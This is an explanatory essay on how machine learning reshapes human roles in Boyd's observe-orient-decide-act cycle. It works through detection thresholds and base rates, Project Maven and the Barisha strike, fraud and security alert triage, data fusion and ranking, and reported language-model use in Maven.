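# How machine learning changes human roles in observe-orient-decide-act decision cycles

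## Boyd's decision cycle and the roles people hold in it

The observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, is a model of how a person or an organisation acts in a situation that keeps changing, often because an opponent is changing it. John Boyd, a colonel in the US Air Force, developed it between the 1970s and the 1990s. In the model, a person observes by taking in information, orients by working out what it means, decides what to do, and then acts. The action changes the situation, so the person observes again and the cycle repeats. The model began in the armed forces and has since spread to business, policing and computer security. *Decision cycle* is the general name for any repeated sequence of this kind.

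Machine learning now does some of the work at each step of the cycle. Software picks out vehicles in aerial images, merges and ranks reports, drafts plans, and in some systems carries out the action. People remain in most of these cycles, but their jobs have changed. An analyst who used to search images now checks a list of detections, and a planner who used to write options now chooses among options written by software. Whether they still catch mistakes depends on what information is available to them at their step and how much time they have.

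### From air combat to a theory of conflict

Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces the decision cycle to Boyd's experience flying the F-86 fighter in Korea. Pilots there relied on their own eyes, early-warning radar and limited radio traffic, and Boyd observed that a pilot who went through the steps faster than his opponent gained a decisive advantage. He later worked out formulas for comparing how well different fighters could manoeuvre, and in the mid-1970s he finished a briefing called "A New Conception of Air to Air Combat". Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, an edition of Boyd's lectures, treat that briefing as the link between his work as a fighter pilot and his work as a strategist. One of its ideas was the fast transient, an abrupt switch from one manoeuvre to another that leaves the opponent responding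 to the previous one.

"Patterns of Conflict", which Boyd first drafted in 1977 and revised until 1987, extended this thinking from the dogfight to war in general. The slides start with air combat and move on to ancient battles, Napoleon, the German blitzkrieg and guerrilla campaigns. Boyd wanted a commander to get inside the opponent's loop, meaning he should create a stream of mismatches between the events the opponent sees or expects and the events he actually has to react to, until the opponent can no longer cope. Speed helps, but so do deception and ambiguity, and all three are aimed at the opponent's grasp of the situation.

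Much of this was lost as the idea spread. Boyd published almost nothing. He presented his ideas in more than 1,500 briefings and kept changing the wording. Most people know the loop as a neat circle of four boxes, which, according to Brown and Osinga, he never drew. In 1996 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised "OODA-loop dominance", meaning that American forces would go through the four steps much more quickly than their opponents. A commentary from INFORMS (2010), the American operations-research society, gives the popular version as "the shorter OODA loop always wins" and calls it an over-simplification. Boyd was partly to blame for the simpler version. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* points out that as late as 1989 he was still describing a plain sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He sketched the full loop only in the 1990s, for his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning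 and Losing".

### What the full diagram contains

Boyd's finished drawing of the cycle, in the appendix to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, has the four headings and many more arrows than a simple circle. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the results of one's own interaction with the environment, and it feeds orientation. Boyd put five connected elements inside orientation: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", his term for taking ideas apart and recombining them. Orientation feeds decision, which he also labelled "hypothesis", treating it as a guess about what will work. Decision feeds action, which he also labelled "test". Feedback from decision and action returns to observation.

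Boyd drew two more arrows from orientation and labelled both "implicit guidance and control". One goes back to observation, because existing beliefs influence where people look. An officer who expects an attack from the north watches the north. The other goes straight to action, skipping decision. A trained pilot who recognises an opponent's turn rolls his own aircraft without comparing options, because comparing them would probably make him too late.

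Boyd thought this second route, the implicit link, was better in a fight. According to *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (2012), he advised using it as much as possible against a thinking opponent. He also recognised that although a stock of practised responses takes a person very efficiently from observation to action, it makes that person predictable, as Small Wars Journal's *OODA Loops in Cyberspace* explains.

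The difference between the two drawings matters for anyone who wants to add software. If the loop is simply four steps to complete as fast as possible, speeding up any step helps. But if orientation directs the other three steps, someone who has misread the situation will only take the wrong action sooner with a faster sensor and a faster weapon. A slide in Boyd's briefing on command and control lists failures such as the evacuation of Saigon, followed by the official response of more sensors, computers and satellites in one giant system. Boyd objected that this way of thinking "emphasizes hardware as the solution", and proposed to build on the implicit understanding between people instead. The scholar James Johnson has since argued that automating the loop with machine learning risks marginalising orientation.

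### Objections, and Brehmer's revision

Some critics reject the model outright. Brown and Osinga report Major J. P. Storr's argument that OODA loops do not exist, since real command involves many decision processes running at once on several levels. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* observes that the model appealed in a fairly constrained setting with limited inputs, and that militaries and businesses have since applied it well beyond that setting. DRDC Toronto (2003), a Canadian defence research centre, judged it outdated as a model of human decision-making. A Canadian alternative, the CECA loop (critique, explore, compare, adapt), begins with a plan. Commanders hold a mental model of how the operation should go, look for information that bears on it, and adapt when events no longer fit it. Boyd probably never meant to exclude this use of expectations to guide observation, and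 the arrow from orientation back to observation in his model allows for it.

The more damaging criticism is that the loop overstates the value of speed because it leaves out delay. Suppose a commander orders a battalion to a new position. The move takes three hours, and word of its arrival takes another half hour to come back. A headquarters that reconsiders every ten minutes will go through about 20 cycles before it sees any effect from the order, and in each cycle someone may be tempted to issue a correction. The corrections then take effect together and overshoot, as happens when someone keeps turning a shower tap while waiting for warm water. Beyond a certain point, faster cycling makes control worse because events outside the headquarters don't speed up with it. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, makes the same point about beliefs and social relationships,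 which change at their own rate however fast a command system runs.

The diagram also has no box for the commander's goal. The cycle starts with observation and repeats with no end point.

Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who studied military command, tried to fix these problems with his Dynamic OODA loop. He combined Boyd's model with the account of command in control theory, the study of how systems use feedback to steer themselves. The loop begins with a mission. The staff then engage in sensemaking, working out what the situation implies for the mission and what they could do about it. Their decision produces orders, and the orders produce activity in the field, though friction can limit its effects. Sensors and reports tell the staff what those effects were. Delay can arise at any of these steps, and the designer of a headquarters can look for where it does. The loop ends when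 the force has accomplished the mission or a superior withdraws it.

The criticism about intent applies more to the diagram of the loop than to Boyd's own thinking. "Patterns of Conflict" describes a mission as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior gives him wide freedom over the means. The widely copied diagram omits this idea.

### Four functions that software can take over separately

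Engineers, rather than Boyd or Brehmer, asked which parts of the cycle to give to a machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently accomplishes a function that a human formerly carried out. This definition suggests that the machine takes over the task and the person is free of it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) start instead from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They therefore ask designers to judge a system by how it affects the mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss of the people who work with it. Designers are also asked to consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

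"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The four functions correspond reasonably well to Boyd's steps of observe, orient, decide and act.

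| Boyd's step | Function | What software may do | What a person may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Acquiring information | Point sensors, filter signals, flag objects | Search, or check what the software flagged |
| Orient | Analysing information | Merge reports, classify, rank, predict | Interpret, look for what the ranking left out |
| Decide | Selecting a decision | Propose options, score them, pick one | Write options, choose, approve or veto |
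| Act | Carrying out the decision | Send the order, steer, fire | Execute by hand, watch, interrupt |

The fit is loosest in the second row, because analysis is only one of the five things Boyd placed inside orientation. A program that merges and ranks reports automates part of that analysis. An officer's experience and cultural assumptions still affect how they read the ranking, for better or worse. Raska forecasts that all four steps will become more automated, ending with machine-to-machine execution under rules of engagement that people set in advance. The four-function model does not require the functions to be automated together.

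### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate about these systems mostly uses coarser terms. A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each action before it happens. A human is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if no one can intervene in time.

These labels describe the last part of the cycle, selecting and executing a decision. In the 1970s, Sheridan and another engineer, William Verplank, devised a ten-level scale of automation, and the three labels correspond to levels in its upper half. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, so the person is in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion and is on the loop, provided that time is long enough to be useful. From level 7 upwards the person is out of the loop. The computer acts without waiting, and the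 levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. Neither the labels nor the scale specifies who found the information or who interpreted it.

Two hypothetical air-defence posts each have a human in the loop. At the first, software scans the radar, discards whatever it classes as birds or clutter, labels the remaining objects and recommends which to shoot down, and an officer approves every launch. At the second, officers watch the raw radar picture and identify each object themselves, and the software only computes how to hit the one they choose. If the software at the first post mistakes a cruise missile for a bird, it makes no recommendation, so the officer has nothing to approve or refuse. Her approval therefore protects against some false alarms (flagging something that is not there) but not against misses (failing to flag something that is). The officers at the second post would have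 the missile on their screens, though they work more slowly and after some hours will miss things too.

A useful description of a system therefore gives a level of automation for each function. For the first post, that would be automatic acquisition, automatic analysis, a machine recommendation with human approval, and automatic execution. But when software follows Boyd's implicit route, going directly from classifying an object to acting on it, there is no separate decision for a person to make or approve. Any judgement people exercised came earlier, when they set the criteria.

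### Scores, and how people respond to them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. Engineers collect inputs *x*, such as patches of aerial photographs, and the right answer *y* for each, such as 1 for "tank" and 0 for "no tank". They choose a function *f* with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm changes those numbers step by step to reduce the average error between *f(x)* and *y*. Given a new photograph, the fitted function returns a score, such as 0.87. This can be read as an 87 per cent probability only if somebody has compared such scores with outcomes, and a high score does not prove that the new photograph resembles the old ones. Somebody also has to choose the threshold above which the software raises an alert. Lowering it produces fewer misses and more false alarms. Language models work on the same principle. The function scores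 every possible next fragment of a word, and a program builds a text, such as a draft plan, by picking one fragment after another.

People can make two kinds of mistake with such output. Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, as when an operator accepts the label "hostile" for an aircraft that is transmitting an airliner's code. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output although it is more reliable than the alternative, as when a logistics officer sees a forecast fail once and goes back to his own estimates, which fail more often. Experimenters cannot detect either mistake from the acceptance rate alone, because an operator who accepts 95 out of 100 recommendations may have rejected exactly the five bad ones or may have stopped checking. They therefore plant known errors and count how many the operators catch.

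### Hours and microseconds

The time available for such checking varies widely from one cycle to another. In *Sensemaking in the Fog of War*, Jensen and Brehmer gave 99 Army captains at the Swedish National Defence College six hours to write part of a brigade order. The captains worked in 16 teams of five to seven, each with one member acting as brigade commander. Half of the teams knew the location of every enemy unit, and the other half had the less complete information that a staff would normally expect. Using video recordings, the researchers distinguished two strands of sensemaking, one of which concerned the mission and what it required, a question that Boyd's diagram leaves out. If software had produced a draft order in the first minute, the teams would still have had nearly six hours to check it.

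At the other extreme, an electronic trading system reads a price change on an exchange, compares it with a model's estimate, and sends or cancels an order within microseconds. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, in which time a system that took ten microseconds per cycle would complete 25,000 cycles. Nobody approves individual orders. Traders and engineers choose the model beforehand, cap the system's losses, and keep a switch to stop it. They are therefore on the loop for the trading day but out of the loop for any single trade.

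## Observe: from searching for signs to checking machine detections

Observation used to be mostly searching. In the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast conversation (Bateman and Manson, 2026), describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Satellites added to the backlog. Maxar, a satellite company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Software can now go through this material first and mark what may matter.

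### From a sensor to an alert

In a typical image detection system, a camera on a drone or satellite records a scene, and a program cuts the recording into frames or tiles small enough for the model to process. The model draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score. With video, another program links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that a single truck does not set off 30 alerts a second. If the score is above the threshold, the box appears on an analyst's screen. The analyst may check an older image or a radar track of the same spot, then confirms, relabels or rejects the detection.

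Users can set their own conditions in addition to the threshold. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the data company Palantir that merges feeds from satellites, radars and other sensors. Palantir claims that it can automatically notify operators when the data meet rules they have set. For instance, an officer might ask for an alert only when three launchers are within a kilometre of a road. That would spare her many useless alerts, but she would not be alerted if there were only two launchers. Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without examining it.

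### Thresholds, base rates and the reviewer's day

Suppose a day's imagery shows 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software flags 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 objects. The analyst gets 90 true alerts and 495 false ones. Only about 15 per cent of the 585 alerts are right, even though the software detects most launchers, because the low false-alarm rate applies to 99 times as many objects as there are launchers.

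The general formula needs three numbers. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of all objects that are real targets. Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are right is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.01, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, this comes to 0.009 / 0.0585, or 15 per cent. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, fewer than 2 in 100 alerts from the same software would be correct.

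Moving the threshold changes *d* and *f* together. The table below varies only the threshold, keeping the same model and the 100 launchers. It assumes that the scores of launchers and of other objects follow two bell curves of equal width, a textbook simplification. Scores from real detectors don't follow these curves as neatly, but the trade-off is in the same direction.

| Threshold | Launchers flagged | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Launchers missed | Review at one minute per alert |
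|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 1,980 | 5% | 2 | 35 hours |
| Medium | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 | 10 hours |
| High | 73 | 99 | 42% | 27 | 3 hours |
| Very high | 43 | 10 | 81% | 57 | 1 hour |

At the low setting, the review takes more than four analysts a full shift each, and 19 out of 20 boxes contain nothing of interest. At the very high setting, one analyst finishes within an hour. She will probably think better of the software at this setting because four out of five boxes are right, even though it misses more launchers, over half of the total.

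The analyst cannot notice missed objects from her own work because they never reach her, just as the air-defence officer could not notice that his software had classified a missile as a bird. Somebody has to look for them separately. At the medium threshold, the software leaves 9,415 objects unflagged, 10 of them launchers, so a random sample of 200 would contain no launcher about four times out of five. Checking the objects that scored just under the threshold finds more misses for the same effort, but it would not find a launcher that the model scored close to zero, for instance because of a new kind of netting.

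Human confirmation removes many false alarms, but not all. If the analyst confirms 95 per cent of the true alerts at the medium threshold and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false ones, she passes on about 86 launchers and 25 other objects, so more than a fifth of the confirmed targets are wrong. That share could be higher if she and the software tend to make the same mistakes, such as taking a long lorry with a tube on its back for a launcher.

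Base rates also explain why the same detector can be acceptable in one place and dangerous in another. Manson told Bateman she had heard an argument for using imperfect recognition software at sea in a war with China: once merchant ships have had time to leave an area, nearly everything still there belongs to the enemy. If half of the 10,000 objects in the example were targets, 95 per cent of the software's alerts would be correct. In a city, where most vehicles and people are civilian, the base rate is low again. The argument for the sea also depends on the merchant ships having actually left, which the detector itself does not establish.

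### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The best-documented military case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes the first product, an algorithm for recognising objects in video from the ScanEagle reconnaissance drone. The team sent it to the Middle East that December, after six months of development. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the software also arrived at an airbase in Somalia that month. Google, the first commercial partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it.

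CSIS uses "Maven" for the whole programme, including the models that detect objects, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform that displays their output and much else. The platform goes back to Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project's daily work. According to Manson, he wanted a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click on a white dot and get coordinates for a strike. Cukor has said that before such tools his people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. This is his own estimate, and he may be biased because he ran the project, but it suggests that he wanted to remove the work of gathering data.

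By 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Users see yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Analysts are responsible for reviewing the labels, and the platform has tools for doing that quickly. It has since added language models that answer questions in ordinary English.

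Use of the Maven Smart System has grown very fast. CSIS reports that it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon official James Mazol, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and linked the increase to the war against Iran. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, had ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent item in the defence budget, by the end of September. Palantir's 2024 contract was worth up to $480 million, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The ceiling was later nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

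From 1 October 2026, authorised Marines at every level of the service could get Maven accounts. About 5,500 had used the system in a single month that summer (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In November, the US Coast Guard added Maven to its modernisation plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

These numbers do not show how many people check detections, because Maven has other uses. The Marines file their situation reports through a Maven application, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the newer uses. It is also unclear how much imagery work has moved from searching to checking detections. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) maintains that American intelligence and defence organisations still rely predominantly on people to go through imagery.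 SCSP argues for faster adoption and calls this reliance a strategic vulnerability, so it has an interest in making the gap look large. Still, its description is useful evidence that people continue to search imagery themselves.

### Published accuracy figures

The most widely quoted figures come from Manson's 2024 report for Bloomberg. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that she had visited the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and seen an unclassified demonstration. Soldiers of the corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in snow. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) still put Maven's figure at roughly 60 per cent and named camouflage as one cause of misses.

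Trajectory Magazine repeats an older, higher figure, from a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials. The difference does not mean that the software got worse, because the early trial concerned drone video from the Middle East and the later comparison concerned tanks. According to Manson, the American models had not learned to deal with snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Staff gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and had engineers retrain the algorithms overnight, after which the software began to detect objects. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular model, set of objects and set of conditions, and may no longer hold once any of these changes.

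The 2024 figures also omit the false-alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate how many of the boxes on an analyst's screen were right. They do allow a rough comparison of ways to divide the work, if we assume that people and software make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 tanks, analysts who search all the images themselves find 84. Analysts who look only at what the software flags, and recognise the tanks there at their usual rate, find 84 per cent of 60, or about 50. If both search everything and the analysts also use the software's alerts as a second opinion, they miss only the tanks that both overlook, and find about 94.

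On these numbers, a person who only checks alerts finds fewer tanks than one who searches every image. The case for the software is that people were never able to do that. Analysts with time for a tenth of the images would find about 8 of the 100 tanks, while software and a person checking its alerts would find 50. Whether the software helps therefore depends on the backlog. An analyst alone may do better with images from a single drone over a single road, but she could not search the daily output of a satellite fleet.

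Newer official statements are more favourable but harder to use as evidence. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which built Maven's image models, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved them to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That may be true for some objects in good weather, but an outsider cannot tell without test conditions and error rates. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports the agency's director as saying that analysts sorted through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with help from computer vision.

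According to CSIS, in exercises in 2023 and 2024 a targeting cell of about 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of one that had used more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If a cell handles as much work with a hundredth of the staff, each person has far more to check, and measuring the amount of work done doesn't show how well they checked it.

Manson also reports that engineers repurposed Maven's algorithms to run on board drones and trained them on large amounts of data about Chinese ships. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but the effort failed, partly because the software was difficult to fit to many different drones and partly because the algorithms arrived late. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office in charge of Maven the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization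 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the office to give the public the kind of information its predecessor had supplied.

### The Barisha strike

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was riding home from a day's work at an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

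The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so what is known about it comes largely from her reporting.

If that account is right, the software worked as its designers intended and detected a vehicle that a human had missed. But the detection did not show whether the men inside were a threat. Somebody had to judge that from context, and during a raid on one of the most wanted men in the world, an unexpected vehicle nearby was easy to read as hostile. A correct detection can therefore lead to a wrongful attack, and an accuracy test that checks only whether the software recognised a vehicle would count that detection as a success.

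It is hard to say whether raids with such software are more or less dangerous to civilians. Without the detection, the three men might have driven home, but fighters coming to al-Baghdadi's aid might also have got through. Looking for broader evidence in Somalia, Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, with no sign that the software had reduced it. This counts against the claim that better detection by itself protects civilians, but it does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the number of strikes involving Maven remains classified. People also miss things unaided. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that analysts overlooked changes in satellite images before the missile strike on a school at Minab.

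### Payment fraud and security alerts

The same arithmetic applies to banks and computer-security teams, usually at lower base rates. A card issuer's model scores each payment before the issuer approves or declines it. If 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, a model that flags 90 per cent of the frauds and 1 per cent of the honest payments produces 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 8 per cent of its alerts are correct. Checking all the alerts at three minutes each would occupy about 68 people for a full working day, while customers waited at the till.

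Issuers therefore often use two thresholds. The bank automatically approves payments that score below the lower one and declines those that score above the upper one. For payments in between, it may ask the customer to confirm on a phone. The customer usually knows whether the payment is genuine, whereas an imagery analyst has no such person to ask. The bank's investigators handle the disputed and complicated cases, such as those in which a fraudster has talked a customer into approving the transfer.

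Misses are also easier to discover in card fraud detection. Cardholders who find a strange charge on their statement complain, and the bank can then count the frauds that its model let through. False alarms above the upper threshold are less visible, because a customer whose card is declined may pay with another one and not report the problem.

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Its software raises an alert when, for example, an employee's account logs in from two countries within an hour. Junior analysts traditionally went through these alerts one by one, closed the harmless ones and passed the rest to more experienced colleagues. Triage software can take over part of this sorting by grouping related alerts, collecting the account's recent activity and closing the cases it scores as harmless.

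Automatic closure adds a second threshold behind the first. A hypothetical team gets 2,000 alerts a day, 20 of them from real attacks. Its triage software closes 90 per cent of the harmless alerts and 5 per cent of the real ones. The analysts then receive 217 alerts, of which 9 per cent are real instead of 1 per cent, but the software closes one real alert a day. An analyst who reviewed all 2,000 might have missed more than one through boredom, so automatic closure can reduce misses too. The team can find out whether it does only if somebody regularly reopens a sample of closed alerts.

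Intruders, unlike fraudsters who empty an account, often try to stay unnoticed, so victims may not report the ones that detection software misses. To find these misses, some security analysts spend part of their time searching the logs without waiting for an alert, much as imagery analysts once searched video. Organisations also hire testers to stage a break-in and record which of the testers' steps raise an alert.

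## Orient: who interprets the situation when software fuses and ranks the data

A confirmed detection gives an analyst a label, a place and a time, such as a truck with a launch tube at a road junction at 09:10. In the orient step, she has to work out whether it is the launcher that a drone filmed yesterday, which unit it belongs to, and whether it matters more than the other objects her colleagues confirmed that morning. Staff used to do this by comparing the output of separate systems, which according to CSIS could mean printouts from terminals in different locations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Maven now puts the records on one map, and software has already merged, matched, summarised or ranked much of what an officer sees when she opens it.

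### What happens before anyone looks at the screen

Software merges records from different sensors by converting them into a common format. The conservative outlet Blaze Media describes a "Maven Ontology", a database that turns images, reports and movements into objects with properties and links, so that analysts work with these objects instead of raw feeds. Such a database might list a building as a barracks. If the soldiers move out and a clinic moves in, the map keeps showing a barracks until somebody changes the entry. An officer looking at the map is then relying on somebody else's judgment, perhaps years old, that the building is military. Analysts can overlook the change in newer images, as they did before the strike on the school at Minab.

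Matching means working out whether two records concern the same thing. Successful matching is the best argument for fusion, the combining of data from several sources. In the launcher detector example, only 15 per cent of the alerts were right, or odds of 18 to 99. Suppose a satellite that detects military radio signals also flags something at the junction, and that it too flags 90 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other objects. Its alert multiplies the odds by 18 (0.9/0.05), giving 324 to 99, or a 77 per cent probability that the object is a launcher.

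That multiplication is valid only if both alerts concern the same vehicle and the two sensors make mistakes independently. If the radio belongs to a command car parked behind the truck, the radio alert is no evidence about the truck. If the extra record is an officer's report about the same image, the probability is still 15 per cent, but software that counts the report as a separate source will show 77 per cent.

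Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff* gives the example of an Iranian who mentions on Telegram that a missile launcher has passed his house. Maven links the remark to radio emissions picked up by a satellite and generates a target. Somebody has to choose how close in time and distance the remark and the emissions must be for the software to treat them as one launcher. The software can join unrelated vehicles if the limits are too loose, or show a single launcher as two if they are too strict.

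Software can also match photographs of people. Wood and colleagues describe Clearview AI, a company that claims to hold 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, and has offered its face-recognition service to Ukraine. They consider its reliability unclear. Even if a system wrongly matched only one face in a million, comparing one photograph with 2 billion images would return 2,000 wrong matches. The operator would see the closest ones, chosen because they look most like the person in the photograph.

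A summary of many reports can leave out an important one. Suppose 39 reports call a convoy military and one, from a villager, says that the lorries carry flour. A summary that calls the convoy military reflects the reports well, but it omits the only one that might change the commander's mind. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system which selects what people see, without disclosing what it rejected, has power over their "cognitive intake".

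Ranking puts a value on each item. A simple ranking program might give every target a score from 0 to 10 for importance and another for urgency, meaning how soon it is likely to move, and then calculate

score = *w* × importance + (1 − *w*) × urgency,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. In this invented example only the weight changes between the last two columns.

| Target | Importance | Urgency | Score with *w* = 0.7 | Score with *w* = 0.3 |
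|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command bunker | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Launcher on a road | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Radar station | 7 | 5 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The bunker moves from first place to last. Whoever set the weight made that decision before the day's data arrived, and an officer with time to examine only one target will look at the one ranked first. The formula also has no term for civilians, so a hospital next to the bunker would not change the bunker's rank.

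Johnson's example of such a choice is medical triage. A NATO command and a team at Johns Hopkins University have worked on a digital assistant that would rank the wounded for treatment when resources are short. It could be quicker and less biased than an exhausted medic. But it would need a rule for whether a badly injured civilian comes before a less badly injured soldier, and that rule can't be derived from medical data.

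### What language models added to Maven

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks. CSIS reports that Claude has since powered Maven's language features. In April 2026, Newsmax's *AI at War* still named Claude as the model that let users ask Maven questions in ordinary English, although a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was ending the arrangement.

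The best-supported claims concern documents and searches. Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe a tool for analysing files that users upload, and another that provides assistants that use an organisation's own information. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and find patterns across time. He also said that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Interpreting intent takes software much further into orientation than detecting a truck in an image does, but the evidence that software helps with this is a former official's description, with no figures on how often the interpretations were right.

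Claims about how this software was used in the war with Iran come mostly from unnamed sources. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* quotes a Washington Post report, attributed to "three people familiar with the system", that Maven helped with real-time targeting and prioritizing targets. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, which also relays the Post, adds that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by strategic importance. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, repeats a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles.

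These accounts do not clearly distinguish what Claude did from what Maven's other software did. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations and former naval intelligence officer, suggests that Maven's algorithms identify potential targets in satellite and other data, while Claude helps planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues against treating Claude as the main driver of American targeting, and gives more weight to Maven and the organisation using it.

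The speed figures need the same caution. According to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. An anonymous geospatial agency official told her that language models had made targeting five times as fast. This is the same ratio, so both figures may come from one source. They also count all targets processed, including any the software misidentified. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

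Some journalists have reported that language models draft legal justifications for strikes, but CSIS's detailed account does not confirm this. The legal work it documents concerns foreign disclosure, the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with allies. Maven has a portal for disclosure requests, where users can search a library of policies with a language model. A mistake there might send a secret to the wrong ally, but it would not make an unlawful strike look lawful.

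When users ask questions in plain language, the software also does some of the interpretation they once had to do themselves. An officer searching an ordinary database for threats to an airfield has to define a threat, perhaps as any launcher within 80 kilometres. If she asks a language model which sites threaten the airfield, the model has to interpret "threaten". It may include a warehouse because a report links the building to a militia, or omit a launcher because its crew was last seen leaving. A colleague who words the question differently may get a different list. She can ask the software to show the search it ran and the records behind each answer, but she has to think to request them.

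### Johnson's argument for human orientation

Johnson bases his argument on the central place of orientation in Boyd's full diagram. Machine learning works by induction, filling in missing information from patterns in past examples. Johnson accepts that this helps with satellite navigation, logistics, sorting open-source reports and watching many data feeds at once. He doubts that it works for command, because war seldom repeats itself and opponents try to change the rules. People can use abduction, which is reasoning to the best explanation of an odd fact, even when they have never seen one like it.

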